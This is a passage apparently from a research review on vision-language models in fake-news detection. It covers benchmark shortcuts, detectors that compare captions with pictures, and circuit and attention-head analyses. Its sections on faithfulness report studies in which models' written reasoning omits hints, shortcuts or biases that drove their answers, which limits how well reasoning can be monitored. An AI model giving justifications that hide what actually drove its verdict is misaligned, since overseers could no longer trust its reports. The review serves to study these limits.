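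It is also unclear what a high score on Pheme measures. The split comes from *MFAN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which used 2,018 tweets with pictures about five news events and counted 590 of them as false rumours. But according to *ISBC* (2026), the full collection for these events has only 393 rumours that proved false, along with 1,008 that proved true and 571 that remained unverified. At least a third of the 590 "fake" posts were therefore not known to be false, and a detector can do well by recognising how people write about unconfirmed reports. Pictures may also add little to the score. The detector in *MFAN* scored 88.73% on Pheme with pictures and 85.66% without them.

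Other datasets have similar problems. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, point out that detectors can solve many items in such benchmarks from the text alone or the picture alone. Detectors sometimes rely more on the pictures than on the text. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, trained 675 simple detectors on three other benchmarks. Removing the pictures lowered precision, averaged over the classes, by 13.4 points, while removing the text lowered it by 4.8. But a detector that relies on pictures may be recognising AI-generated images rather than comparing the pictures with the text.

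### Descriptions that contradict the picture

To test more directly whether the detectors compare text with pictures, the researchers took the pictures from 100 real news posts in Pheme's test set. With GPT-6.1 Sol's help, they wrote an accurate four-clause description of each picture. They made four false versions of each description by replacing one short phrase with one that contradicted the picture. The false detail concerned an object, the scene, an event (such as an action or posture), or something else that could be checked against the picture, such as an attribute or readable text. The instructions ruled out edits that made the description contradict itself, so that a detector would need the picture to find the error.

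For comparison, the researchers also made harmless edits by replacing "shown" with "pictured", and paraphrased each accurate description. The table gives how many texts each detector labelled correctly.

| Text shown with the picture | Correct label | Number | LoRA-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | MLCCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description with a false object | Fake | 100 | 23 | 50 |
| Description with a false scene | Fake | 100 | 23 | 52 |
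| Description with a false event | Fake | 100 | 14 | 34 |
| Description with another false claim | Fake | 100 | 14 | 33 |
| Original post | Real | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| Accurate description | Real | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accurate description, harmless edit | Real | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Accurate description, paraphrased | Real | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The plain model caught only 74 of the 400 false descriptions, although it classified over 90% of Pheme's ordinary posts correctly. MLCCD caught 169, with almost no additional false alarms. Both did worse when the false phrase was a smaller part of the text. The plain model caught 15% and MLCCD 36% when the phrase made up at most 5% of the tokens, compared with 23% and 52% when it made up 10–20%.

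A detector can evidently be accurate on Pheme while rarely reacting to a contradiction between text and picture. Why the plain model reacts so rarely is less clear. It learned what "fake" means from rumours on Twitter, and a careful description of a photograph with one wrong detail does not resemble a rumour. Both detectors labelled every accurate description "real", but not every original post, so the descriptive style may push the answer towards "real". The model might then detect a contradiction, but too weakly to change its verdict. Asking an untuned Qwen3-VL-8B whether each description matches its picture would show how many of the contradictions it can detect.

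The gain from MLCCD is much larger here than on Pheme's ordinary posts, and too large to be due to chance in which pictures the researchers chose. It could still depend on the training run, since they trained each detector with only one seed. MLCCD also missed 231 of the 400 contradictions, including half of the false objects.

### Replacing the picture with gray

MLCCD might also detect the false edits from the text alone, for instance because they make a description less plausible. To test this, the researchers took its logit for "fake" on each false description and subtracted its logit on the matching harmless edit. The difference averaged 4.84 with the original pictures and 0.96 when each picture was replaced with a uniform gray image of the same size.

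They also replaced pictures with ones from different news events. They found suitable replacements for 64 of the 100 pictures, which gave 256 pairs of descriptions. The average difference fell from 4.70 to 1.02. A detector that compares text with pictures should behave this way, because both descriptions in a pair are now wrong about the picture and neither should score much higher than the other.

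About four fifths of MLCCD's response therefore depends on having the right picture, which is the best evidence that it compares the two sources. The remaining fifth probably comes from the wording. The harmless edits are a weak control for wording because they always swap the same two words, while the false phrases vary in content and length.

A large average response does not guarantee a correct verdict, because the logit can rise without changing the answer. The researchers report the measure only for MLCCD, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from a stronger response and how much from a lower threshold for "fake".

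MLCCD subtracts separate vectors for text and image, so it may be making the comparison itself, as a probe could if it had separate access to a caption and its evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-VL had already found the contradictions and failed to report them.

### When the text or picture goes missing

HMDR addresses a different problem, which is that posts often lose their text or picture when people crop or repost them. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* that a detector should then judge only what is left. In the flood post, the photograph and caption are false only in combination, so a detector that receives either one alone should label it "real".

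This is hard to learn from ordinary training data, where each label applies to the whole post. A detector trained on the flood post learns that the post is fake, but not whether the photograph or the caption makes it fake. Qian and colleagues try to separate the two sources inside the model without labelling them separately. They fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B on complete posts and work with the eight layers that use ordinary attention, with 16 heads each.

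Before fine-tuning, they run the model on 128 training posts and measure how much attention each head pays to the text and to the image from the answer position. Because an image can have far more tokens than a text, they divide each total by the number of tokens. The text preference is:

p = text attention per token / (text attention per token + image attention per token)

Suppose a head gives a total weight of 0.24 to 60 text tokens and 0.20 to 200 image tokens. That is 0.004 per text token and 0.001 per image token, so p = 0.8. Each head then belongs partly to three groups:

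text weight = p², image weight = (1 − p)², interaction weight = 2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, the weights are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32. The three weights add up to 1 for any p. A head with p = 0.5 has an interaction weight of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 in each of the other two groups.

These weights show where a head attends, but not whether the verdict depends on that head. Researchers can test for dependence by disabling heads. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), masking the 5% of heads with the highest attention-based scores lowered performance on two tasks by 42.5 and 62.3 points. HMDR uses the weights to change how the model learns.

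The first change, head regulation, applies when a post has both text and picture. At each layer, it computes what share of the relevant attention each group receives and gives the group a factor:

factor = 1 + 1/3 − share

A group with a third of the attention has a factor of 1. If the text group has a share of 0.6, the image group 0.1 and the interaction group 0.3, the factors are 0.73, 1.23 and 1.03. The head with p = 0.8 gets a weighted mix of these, 0.85, and a head with p = 0.2 gets 1.15. The model rescales the heads' factors to average 1, then multiplies each head's output by its factor. This strengthens heads that favour the source getting less attention, so that the detector doesn't learn to ignore that source. When the text or picture is missing, HMDR doesn't adjust the heads.

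The second change is an invariance loss, an extra term that training tries to minimise. It is needed because a head that attends to text can still pass on image information that the text tokens picked up in earlier layers. The researchers add up the heads' outputs at the answer position, using the text weights, to get a text vector. They then replace the post's picture with one from another post and compute the vector again. If it depends only on the text, it should not change:

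loss = squared distance between the two vectors / sum of their squared lengths

The loss is 0 if the vectors are identical, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are equally long and opposite in direction. The researchers apply the same loss to the image vector when they replace the text. The interaction group has no such constraint, because it is supposed to represent how the two sources relate.

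To check the effect of the loss, Qian and colleagues swapped texts and pictures between 24 pairs of validation posts per dataset. With the loss, the text vector changed less when the picture was swapped in seven of eight layers on one dataset and six of eight on the other. The image vector changed less when the text was swapped in all eight layers on the first dataset and seven on the second. So the loss did make the two vectors more independent, but the vectors are only used in training, and this test doesn't show whether verdicts improve.

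### Does HMDR recognise genuine text and pictures?

Qian and colleagues tested HMDR on two datasets. The first, *FineFake* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), contains 16,909 news items from the fact-checking site Snopes, social media and official news sites. Five annotators sorted the fake items by what was wrong with them. The second, MDSM, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Coherence Trap*, contains news photographs with swapped or altered faces, and false texts that Qwen2-VL wrote to match the pictures. Qian and colleagues used the part based on The New York Times.

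Qian and colleagues derived the labels for individual texts and images from these categories. For example, they counted both the text and the image as genuine if the FineFake annotators had blamed a mismatch between the two. This is reasonable for cases like the flood post, but the annotators did not judge the text and the image separately, so some of these labels may be wrong.

The table compares how often HMDR and the same Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA alone gave the right label when they received only the text or only the picture.

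| What the detector receives | LoRA, FineFake | HMDR, FineFake | LoRA, MDSM | HMDR, MDSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine text from a fake item | 20.68% | 44.07% | 61.84% | 99.20% |
| Genuine text from a real item | 79.28% | 84.21% | 62.27% | 98.63% |
| Fabricated text | 74.75% | 75.91% | 99.72% | 95.64% |
| Genuine picture from a fake item | 24.75% | 65.42% | 12.81% | 61.94% |
| Genuine picture from a real item | 56.30% | 84.94% | 90.66% | 99.04% |
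| Fabricated picture | 71.46% | 40.78% | 74.01% | 70.16% |

HMDR recognised far more of the genuine texts and pictures that came from fake posts. On complete posts, its macro-F1 score was about the same as the LoRA model's on FineFake (81.7% against 81.6%) and slightly higher on MDSM (89.9% against 87.3%).

For FineFake's pictures, however, most of the improvement comes from answering "real" more often. The LoRA model called 75% of the genuine pictures from fake items fake, and 71% of the fabricated ones, so it could not tell them apart. HMDR called only 35% of the genuine pictures fake, but also only 41% of the fabricated ones. With 295 genuine and 515 fabricated pictures, that 6-point gap could be chance. HMDR's overall accuracy on single pictures was 72.6%, while always answering "real" would score 77.7%, although HMDR's macro-F1 was higher (61.1% against 43.7%).

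Both detectors did distinguish between pictures from real items and pictures from fake ones. HMDR classified only 15% of the pictures from real items as fake. The detectors may be responding to where a picture comes from, a shortcut like the one suspected in Factify2. In FineFake, 67% of items from Snopes are fake, compared with 5% from official news sites.

The result for FineFake's texts is more encouraging, because HMDR separates genuine from fabricated text to some extent. Among texts from fake items, it labeled 76% of the fabricated ones fake, but it also wrongly labeled 56% of the genuine ones fake. The LoRA model had labeled a slightly higher share of the genuine texts fake than of the fabricated ones.

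Near-perfect text scores on MDSM are weak evidence that a detector can check facts. The fabricated texts come from Qwen2-VL, while most genuine ones come from journalists, so a detector can succeed by recognising the style of AI-written text. The LoRA model already recognised almost every fabricated text, but it also labelled 38% of the genuine ones fake. Qian and colleagues always used a threshold of 50%. Neither detector had trained on posts with a missing part, so much of HMDR's gain may come from that threshold suiting its scores better on such posts. Reporting the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show whether HMDR also separates genuine from fabricated texts better.

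Another doubt is that the pictures in MDSM may themselves reveal an item's label. Given only the pictures, the LoRA model accepted 91% of the genuine ones from real items but only 13% of the genuine ones that had accompanied a fabricated text, although both groups consist of unaltered news photographs. A gap this large suggests that the groups differ in their files, for example in compression, or in the choice of photographs. HMDR had a smaller gap, accepting 99% and 62%.

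### Shuffling the head weights

The gains could come from the additional training signal in general rather than from how HMDR groups the heads. Removing the invariance loss lowered the average macro-F1 on text alone and pictures alone from 67.5% to 61.5% on FineFake and from 89.9% to 77.0% on MDSM. On FineFake, removing it also raised the score on complete posts by 1.4 points, perhaps because the loss discourages some useful mixing of text and image. Disabling head regulation lowered the averages about as much as removing the loss did on FineFake, and less on MDSM.

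A sharper test keeps the invariance loss but gives each head the weights of another head in the same layer when computing it. Head regulation keeps the correct weights, so only the loss changes. If it matters which heads count as text heads and which as image heads, this swap should remove much of the loss's benefit.

| Version | FineFake, text only | FineFake, picture only | MDSM, text only | MDSM, picture only |
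|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDR | 73.9% | 61.1% | 97.3% | 82.6% |
| Without the invariance loss | 70.7% | 52.3% | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| With shuffled weights in the loss | 73.4% | 59.0% | 19.5% | 76.8% |

On FineFake, the shuffled version kept most of the macro-F1 gain, and its average accuracy was slightly higher than HMDR's (75.4% against 74.9%). Invariance training seems to help on this dataset regardless of which heads it treats as text or image heads.

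On MDSM, shuffling lowered the score for single texts to 19.5%, almost exactly what a detector would get by calling every text fake. This could mean that the right grouping is essential on MDSM, but the detector may also have kept its ability to tell the texts apart and shifted its threshold so far that it gave every text the same answer. Qian and colleagues tried only one shuffle and one seed per dataset. Testing several shuffles, each with several seeds, would show whether such a collapse is typical.

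### Detecting a contradiction and explaining a verdict

Even a detector that reliably found contradictions would not explain how the original VLM reaches its verdicts. MLCCD trains a new network to combine hidden states, and its routers select the layers that help this new classifier, which may not be the layers where Qwen3-VL computes its answer. HMDR's fine-tuning changes the model that the method is supposed to describe. The head weights are calculated before fine-tuning and stay fixed, while training changes the attention patterns on which they were based.

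The edited descriptions would still be useful for studying the plain LoRA-tuned model, because each pair keeps the same picture and changes only one phrase. Researchers could copy the hidden states at that phrase from the run with the false description into the run with the accurate one, layer by layer, and measure how the margin for "fake" changes. They could repeat this with the gray image. If copying the states raised the margin only with the original picture, the plain model would be comparing the phrase with the picture, even where its verdict stayed "real". If copying them didn't change the margin at any layer, the comparison that MLCCD benefits from would probably happen in the added network.

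## Whether written reasoning shows how a verdict was reached

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and some fact-checking models add a justification to every verdict. This text is much easier to read than hidden states. But a persuasive justification may be false, and even a true one may not describe the computation that produced the verdict. Researchers call a justification faithful if it describes that computation.

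Suppose a model refutes the flood caption and explains that the photograph appeared in a news report eight years ago. The explanation is true and should persuade most readers. But it isn't faithful if the model prints "refuted" for any dramatic picture with an urgent caption. An explanation that cited the dramatic picture and urgent caption would be faithful, but it would give a poor reason to reject the claim.

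*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "faithfulness" differently. It measures "visual faithfulness", meaning whether a model's descriptions of a picture are true. The paper reports that models can reach correct answers about a picture even when their reasoning steps misdescribe it. Detecting and rewriting those steps reduced the share of false descriptions while the accuracy of the answers held steady, so many of the answers may not have depended on the false descriptions.

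### Justifications written to fit a label

TRUST-VL, a fact-checking model by Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), receives a picture, a claim, retrieved evidence and a question about one type of falsehood, for example whether the picture and text match. It summarises the claim, describes the picture, compares both with the evidence and then gives a judgement.

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the 198,253 training examples. When its conclusion disagreed with the known label, the researchers gave it hints based on that label, so it wrote some of the reasoning to support a conclusion it had been steered toward. The researchers inspected a subset by hand, and 98.5% of it passed their checks for coherence, correct steps and the right label. These checks cannot establish that the trained model's reasoning is faithful to how it reaches a verdict, because GPT-4o wrote the text they examined.

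TRUST-VL averaged 86.2% accuracy on seven test sets, compared with 77.7% for the runner-up, OpenAI's o1. A version trained to give only the label was 3.7 to 12.2 points less accurate on the four sets used for that comparison. Learning to write reasoning evidently helps, but it may do so by improving the model's hidden states, whether or not a particular verdict depends on the text before it. The largest drop was on Factify2, where the full model scored 99.5%. The earlier probing results suggest that a model can recognise many of Factify2's false claims by their source. If TRUST-VL does this, a justification based on the evidence could be true and persuasive without being faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

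One published example resembles the flood post. A genuine photograph shows the British politician Michael Gove at a school, and the caption places him in Edmonton, northeast London. TRUST-VL correctly labels the post fake. Its written conclusion is that no specific evidence links the picture to Edmonton and that an image search suggests the picture shows a different school visit in 2010. The missing evidence alone would justify only "not enough information", so the verdict should rest on the evidence of the 2010 visit, but the text doesn't show whether it did.

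### The inputs behind an answer and its explanation

An early way to test explanations was to compare which parts of the input affect the answer and which affect the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, did this for four models with 7 billion parameters each. They estimated every input token's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the probability of an output word across different combinations of the other tokens. They then added up the absolute values:

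text share = text contributions / (text contributions + image contributions)

If the text tokens contribute 0.9 in total and the image tokens 0.1, the text share is 90%. On VQA, a set of questions about photographs, the text share was between 85% and 97% when the models answered. Across the tests, the share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models wrote explanations. The drop was larger for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it.

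Parcalabescu and Frank also scored how closely tokens' contributions to the answer matched their contributions to the explanation, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). On VALSE, which tests whether captions fit pictures, three models scored negative and only the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, scored positive.

These results suggest that a model can answer mostly from text and then explain the answer with details from the picture. But an explanation has to name things in the picture, so image tokens should contribute more to the explanation than to the answer, even when the explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank describe their score as a measure of self-consistency that doesn't examine a model's internals in depth.

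### A false sentence at the start of the reasoning

Newer studies change a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested ten open reasoning models with up to 35 billion parameters on 1,000 questions about photographs, 1,000 about charts and 1,000 mathematics problems shown as images. They inserted one sentence at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The sentence was a true statement about the image, a false one, or a neutral remark about examining the image carefully.

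They analysed only questions that a model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and after the true sentence was inserted. They also replaced each picture with text containing the same fact, to find out whether models defer to any earlier text or have particular trouble checking it against pictures. The table shows averages over the ten models. The last column covers only questions that a model could answer both from the picture and from the text that replaced it.

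| Material | Correct after neutral sentence | Correct after false sentence | Answer follows false sentence | Correct after false sentence, with text instead of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% | 85.7% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% | 78.7% |
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% | 86.9% |

In one example, models were asked about the length of a skateboarding boy's hair, which is short and blond in the photograph. The researchers inserted the false sentence "The boy's hair is long." into the models' reasoning. With the photograph, InternVL3.5-8B immediately answered "long". With a written description instead, it cited the phrase "short-haired blond skateboarder" and answered "short". Qwen3.6-35B recovered from the error only with the photograph, where it located the hair, reasoned about the ears and neckline, and answered "short". With the description,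 it ended its reasoning straight after the false sentence and answered "long". It was the only model that did significantly worse with text, on both photographs and charts.

The descriptions make checking easier because they put the answer into words. In a subset of 500 descriptions, the researchers had added a clause about the relevant detail to 110 that lacked it. The advantage of text was larger for these (49 points) but still about 31 points for the other 390. Poor perception doesn't fully explain the failures with pictures either. Even on photographs where a model had assigned the right answer a probability of at least 99%, it answered correctly only 47.5% of the time after the false sentence.

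Accuracy on photographs ranged from 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B. Beginning the false sentence with "Looking at the image" lowered it further in nine of the ten models. This could matter for systems like TRUST-VL, which describe the picture early in their justifications, because an error in that description might carry over into the verdict.

The title's claim that models trust "what they wrote" is slightly overstated, since the researchers wrote the sentence. A model shown short hair would rarely write "long" itself, so the 46% doesn't measure how often models fail to correct their own mistakes. The experiment shows that a sentence in the reasoning can be enough to change an answer, but not that the answer depends on the reasoning in a normal run.

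### Correct answers with incomplete reasoning

InternVL3.5-8B's reasoning about the boy's hair is false, but it seems faithful, because the answer follows from the inserted sentence. Correct answers were often harder to explain from the reasoning. Lyu and colleagues had two language models label 3,000 samples of reasoning written after a false sentence. Among samples with a correct final answer, the reasoning used the true fact without mentioning the false one in 55–61%, and explicitly corrected the false sentence in only 21–26%. When the reasoning didn't mention the false sentence, a reader could not tell whether the model had detected the contradiction or how it had resolved it.

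The reasoning and the final answer sometimes disagreed. In 2,914 of 24,451 responses, the reasoning settled on the false answer, but 742 of these still ended with the correct one. MiMo-VL-7B ended with the correct answer in 290 of its 651 such responses. In these cases, the conclusion written in the reasoning did not determine the final answer.

Lyu and colleagues then looked for an internal cause. Models that followed the false sentence still attended to the image. In nine of twelve combinations of model and material, attention to the image did not clearly differ between responses that followed the sentence and those that recovered. Probes at the end of the false sentence decoded the right attribute in 33–42% of cases, compared with 29% for a guess based only on the false word. The right attribute was therefore at most weakly decodable there, though the image tokens might still have contained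 it.

The logit lens could hardly ever predict at that position whether a model would recover, but over the next 32 tokens it separated the two outcomes in InternVL3.5-8B at every layer tested. The outcome may therefore form while the model writes. However, those tokens can already include the answer, as they did for the boy's hair, so the logit lens may only have detected a word that the model had just written.

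### Making a model check the picture

Strengthening attention to the image barely helped the two models tested, changing their accuracy by −2.7 to +4.7 points. Adding a sentence about checking the statement against the image to the reasoning worked better on photographs, raising all ten models' accuracy by 2 to 15 points. But it lowered Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy on charts by 14.5 points and caused it to answer incorrectly on about a fifth of charts where the inserted statement was true.

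Fine-tuning was more effective. Lyu and colleagues used LoRA to train two models on examples of checking a false sentence against the picture and correcting it. On new questions, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy after a false sentence rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, and MiMo-VL-7B's from 70.3% to 85.2%. Control versions trained on the same questions with true sentences reached 69.6% and 58.8%. The fine-tuned models remained over 93% accurate after true sentences, so they had not simply learned to reject the opening sentence. But the new questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, and real fact-checks might require different kinds of checking.

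Models often write that they will look at a picture again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they then check it effectively. They let a model reason about a picture, swapped the picture for a similar one with a different answer, and added to the model's reasoning a sentence about checking the picture again. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of questions about the new pictures correctly in a normal run, but only 34.1% after the swap. When the request to check again came in a separate user message, accuracy recovered to 85.4%, so the model could still process the new picture despite its earlier reasoning.

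Longer reasoning may make the problem worse. The swap lowered accuracy by 48.3 points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B and by 17.9 points for the instruction-tuned version, which does not use extended reasoning.

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to weak attention, because the user's message raised attention to the image much more than the model's own reminder did. Lyu and colleagues' steering results weaken this explanation, although they come from smaller models. A user's message also starts a new turn, which may lead the model to recheck its answer for reasons other than attention to the image, so greater attention could accompany a successful check without causing it.

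### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can also add a hint to the input and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without a hint. When they marked a wrong answer in the image, the model chose it in 44 scenes, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the mark. Adding a written hint for the same wrong answer made the model's answers worse, although its explanations mentioned the hints more often. The model chose the wrong answer in 49 scenes, and all but 6 of those explanations mentioned at least one hint, but only 8 mentioned the mark in the image.

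A second experiment suggests that reasoning can influence an answer mainly by naming it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed a model 50 recoloured photographs with misleading hints and supplied the beginning of its response. The model answered 30 correctly when given reasoning from a run without hints, 38 when given only the answer from that run, and one when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The remaining reasoning was mostly generic, so more specific observations might have helped.

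This might partly explain why false sentences were so effective on photographs, where they often stated the wrong answer outright. But false sentences also stated the wrong answer outright for chart questions that asked for a single printed value, and models recovered in 74% of those cases, slightly more often than on chart questions that required several steps.

The effect of reasoning also depends on training. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, stopped 18 models at different points in their reasoning and asked for an answer. Models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. On diagram-based mathematics problems, more reasoning steadily improved the accuracy of models trained to reason. It made little difference to the other models,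 and much of their reasoning may justify an answer they have already chosen. But the models trained to reason also sometimes followed misleading text even when their long explanations appeared to rely on the picture.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in models that include visual information in their reasoning. Corrupting that information left accuracy nearly unchanged. They blame training that rewarded models for including visual information whether or not it was correct.

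Models may be especially likely to leave a shortcut out of their explanations if it would sound unreasonable. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned misleading hints more often than other models, but mentioned visual hints less often than written ones. In photographs of celebrities, a person's gender affected how accurately models judged whether their hair was blond. Many explanations mentioned gender, but none gave it as a reason for the answer. If a fact-checking model relied on a logo or an urgent tone, its justification might also leave this out and cite the news page instead.

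## How to test an explanation of a model's internals

An explanation drawn from a model's hidden states can be as convincing as a written justification, and just as wrong. Many features and attention heads are active whenever a model answers, so a researcher can usually find a plausible explanation involving some of them. A useful test must be able to show that the explanation is wrong if it is.

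### Tracing a circuit from image patches to words

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to draw a graph of the computation between a picture and an output word, using Gemma 3-4B-IT, a small open model. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) extended this work on the same model.

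The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a vector x as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list:

features = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the W and b values come from training. An SAE is trained to reconstruct x itself, so it describes a state of the model. A transcoder has the same form, but x is the input of an MLP and the transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output, so it imitates a step of the model's computation. Damianos and colleagues trained both kinds for every layer, with 40,960 features per layer and at most 64 active at a time. Both left about 5% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained.

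To build a graph, Yang and colleagues replace every MLP with its transcoder and run the model once on a picture and a prompt. They freeze the attention weights and the other nonlinear steps at their values from this run, which leaves only multiplications and additions. The nodes are the image and text tokens, the active features and the most likely output words. Each connection has a strength:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the path to the later one

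Suppose a feature for brown water has an activation of 3 at an image token, and the path from it to a "flood" feature at a later token has a weight of 0.4. The brown water feature then contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the "flood" feature. If the other contributions add up to 0.3, the "flood" feature receives 1.5. Extra nodes account for the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's output. The researchers then delete weak connections, and human experts group features that seem to have the same function.

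In one test, researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the features for Mars and activated features from the graph for a picture of Earth, and the output changed to Earth. This shows that the features can control the answer. However, the researchers made such changes in the version with transcoders, not in the original model, and judged the results by inspection.

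Freezing the attention weights is a more serious limitation for fact-checking. A graph can show that a head copied information from the shop sign in the flood photograph, but not why the head attended to the sign instead of the water.

### Removing patches and adding irrelevant pictures

Damianos and colleagues tested whether transcoders identify the parts of a picture that a word depends on. For nouns and adjectives in captions, they calculated how much each image patch contributed to the word's logit, once with transcoders and once with SAEs. They then removed up to ten of the highest-ranked patches and measured the change in the word's probability. Removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the probability more than removing those chosen with SAEs.

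The evidence for this comparison is a set of examples rather than an average over many pictures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. A comparison with random patches would also help, since removing any ten patches from a small object might affect how the model names it.

The researchers ran a control they call false visual grounding, pairing pictures with questions that don't need one, such as "What is 20 + 30?" The highest-ranked patches had no visible connection to the answer, and removing them barely changed its probability. The graphs also showed hardly any connection between the image tokens and the answer.

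The graph result is more informative because the graph could have shown strong connections from the picture and didn't. Removing any ten patches, by contrast, should make little difference if the model doesn't need the picture, even if the method that chose them is useless. A similar control would work for the flood post, where the news page alone can refute the caption. If removing the photograph leaves the verdict and its margin unchanged, a graph that gives the photograph a large role is probably wrong.

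### What an AUROC of 0.68 is worth

Damianos and colleagues also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the graphs. They used 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. The predictors were five properties of each graph, such as its average path length and the average distance in the prompt between connected tokens. These properties differed little between the two groups. Hallucinated answers had an average token distance of 64.5 and an average path length of 3.13, compared with 69.6 and 3.14 for correct answers.

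A logistic regression on the five properties reached an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 60%, where guessing should give 50%. The study's random classifier scored 0.55 on both measures, which suggests that a test on 150 answers is noisy. The standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.59 and 0.77.

The 0.68 means that a randomly chosen wrong verdict would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one 68% of the time. Suppose this carried over to 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between the two averages would flag 396 verdicts, 63 of them wrong, compared with about 40 wrong in a random sample of that size. About 6% of the unflagged verdicts would still be wrong. To catch 90 of the 100 errors, a fact-checker would have to review about 750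 verdicts.

The graphs also take a lot of computing time. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for a simple question about a picture, so 1,000 graphs would take one processor about two weeks. Damianos and colleagues don't claim to beat detectors that use a model's output. Comparing the graphs with the length of the answer and the model's confidence, which take much less computing time to measure, would show whether the graphs add anything to these signals.

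### Why attention to the image does not prove use of it

Two recent studies selected attention heads by where they attend, then intervened on them to test what they do. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B about numbered panels in comic strips and selected the 100 heads whose attention best followed the panel it was asked about. When they forced these heads to attend to another panel, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models to draw a box around a named object and selected heads that attended to the object while the model wrote the coordinates. Disabling just 20 of these "visual retrieval heads" lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. Disabling them also hurt performance on seven other benchmarks, including counting and visual mathematics.

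A high attention weight doesn't prove that a head matters. The head may copy content that is irrelevant to the question, or later layers may not use what it copies. Some image tokens receive a lot of attention in many heads without carrying any information useful for the task.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* tests how much the search method affects which visual heads researchers find. It varies the kind of question (about a panel by number or an object by name), the position attention is measured from (the last prompt token, the question or the answer), and the source of the pictures (comics or COCO photographs). The twelve combinations each give a set of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Changing the pictures left a median of 84 of the 100 heads in place, while changing the kind of question left 55 and changing the position left 49. Two researchers studying the same model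 could therefore report largely different sets of visual heads.

The main test asks which of four objects a photograph shows. The researchers stop a set of heads from attending to the image and measure the fall in the probability of the correct option. They repeat this with a mismatched photograph, which shows none of the four objects:

necessity score = fall with the matched image − fall with the mismatched image

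For one set of heads, the probability fell from 0.995 to 0.883 with matched images and rose from 0.217 to 0.230 with mismatched ones. The score is the drop with matched images minus the drop with mismatched ones, or 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

The subtraction is meant to remove the effects of general damage, but it can't here, because the model is already guessing on mismatched images and has little accuracy left to lose. As further controls, the researchers masked whole layers, 400 random heads and other sets meant to cause general damage, and none scored above 0.025. They also used questions that the model could answer from text alone, shown with an irrelevant photograph. Masking the selected heads' attention to the image had no effect on these.

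The random controls contain as many heads from each layer as the selected set, since heads in some layers may matter more than others. The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If a selected set beats all 20 random sets, its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That isn't convincing after twelve comparisons, because at least one of them could easily turn out this well by luck. The researchers drew 250 random sets for the two strongest candidates. Both beat all 250, which gives each a p-value of 1/251, or 0.048 after correction for twelve comparisons.

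In a second test, the model gets a grid of four photographs. The researchers hide either the photograph with the right answer or one of the others from the heads, so any general damage from hiding a photograph should be the same in both cases. The highest possible score is 0.716. The table gives the scores of heads found with comics and with COCO photographs.

| Question used to find the heads | Attention measured from | One photograph (comics, COCO) | Grid (comics, COCO) |
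|---|---|---|---|
| Panel by number | Last prompt token | −0.009, −0.002 | 0.004, 0.001 |
| Panel by number | Question | 0.043, 0.036 | 0.194, 0.222 |
| Panel by number | Answer | 0.017, 0.038 | 0.226, 0.268 |
| Object by name | Last prompt token | 0.002, −0.002 | 0.005, 0.007 |
| Object by name | Question | 0.116, 0.126 | 0.381, 0.333 |
| Object by name | Answer | 0.030, 0.010 | 0.247, 0.181 |

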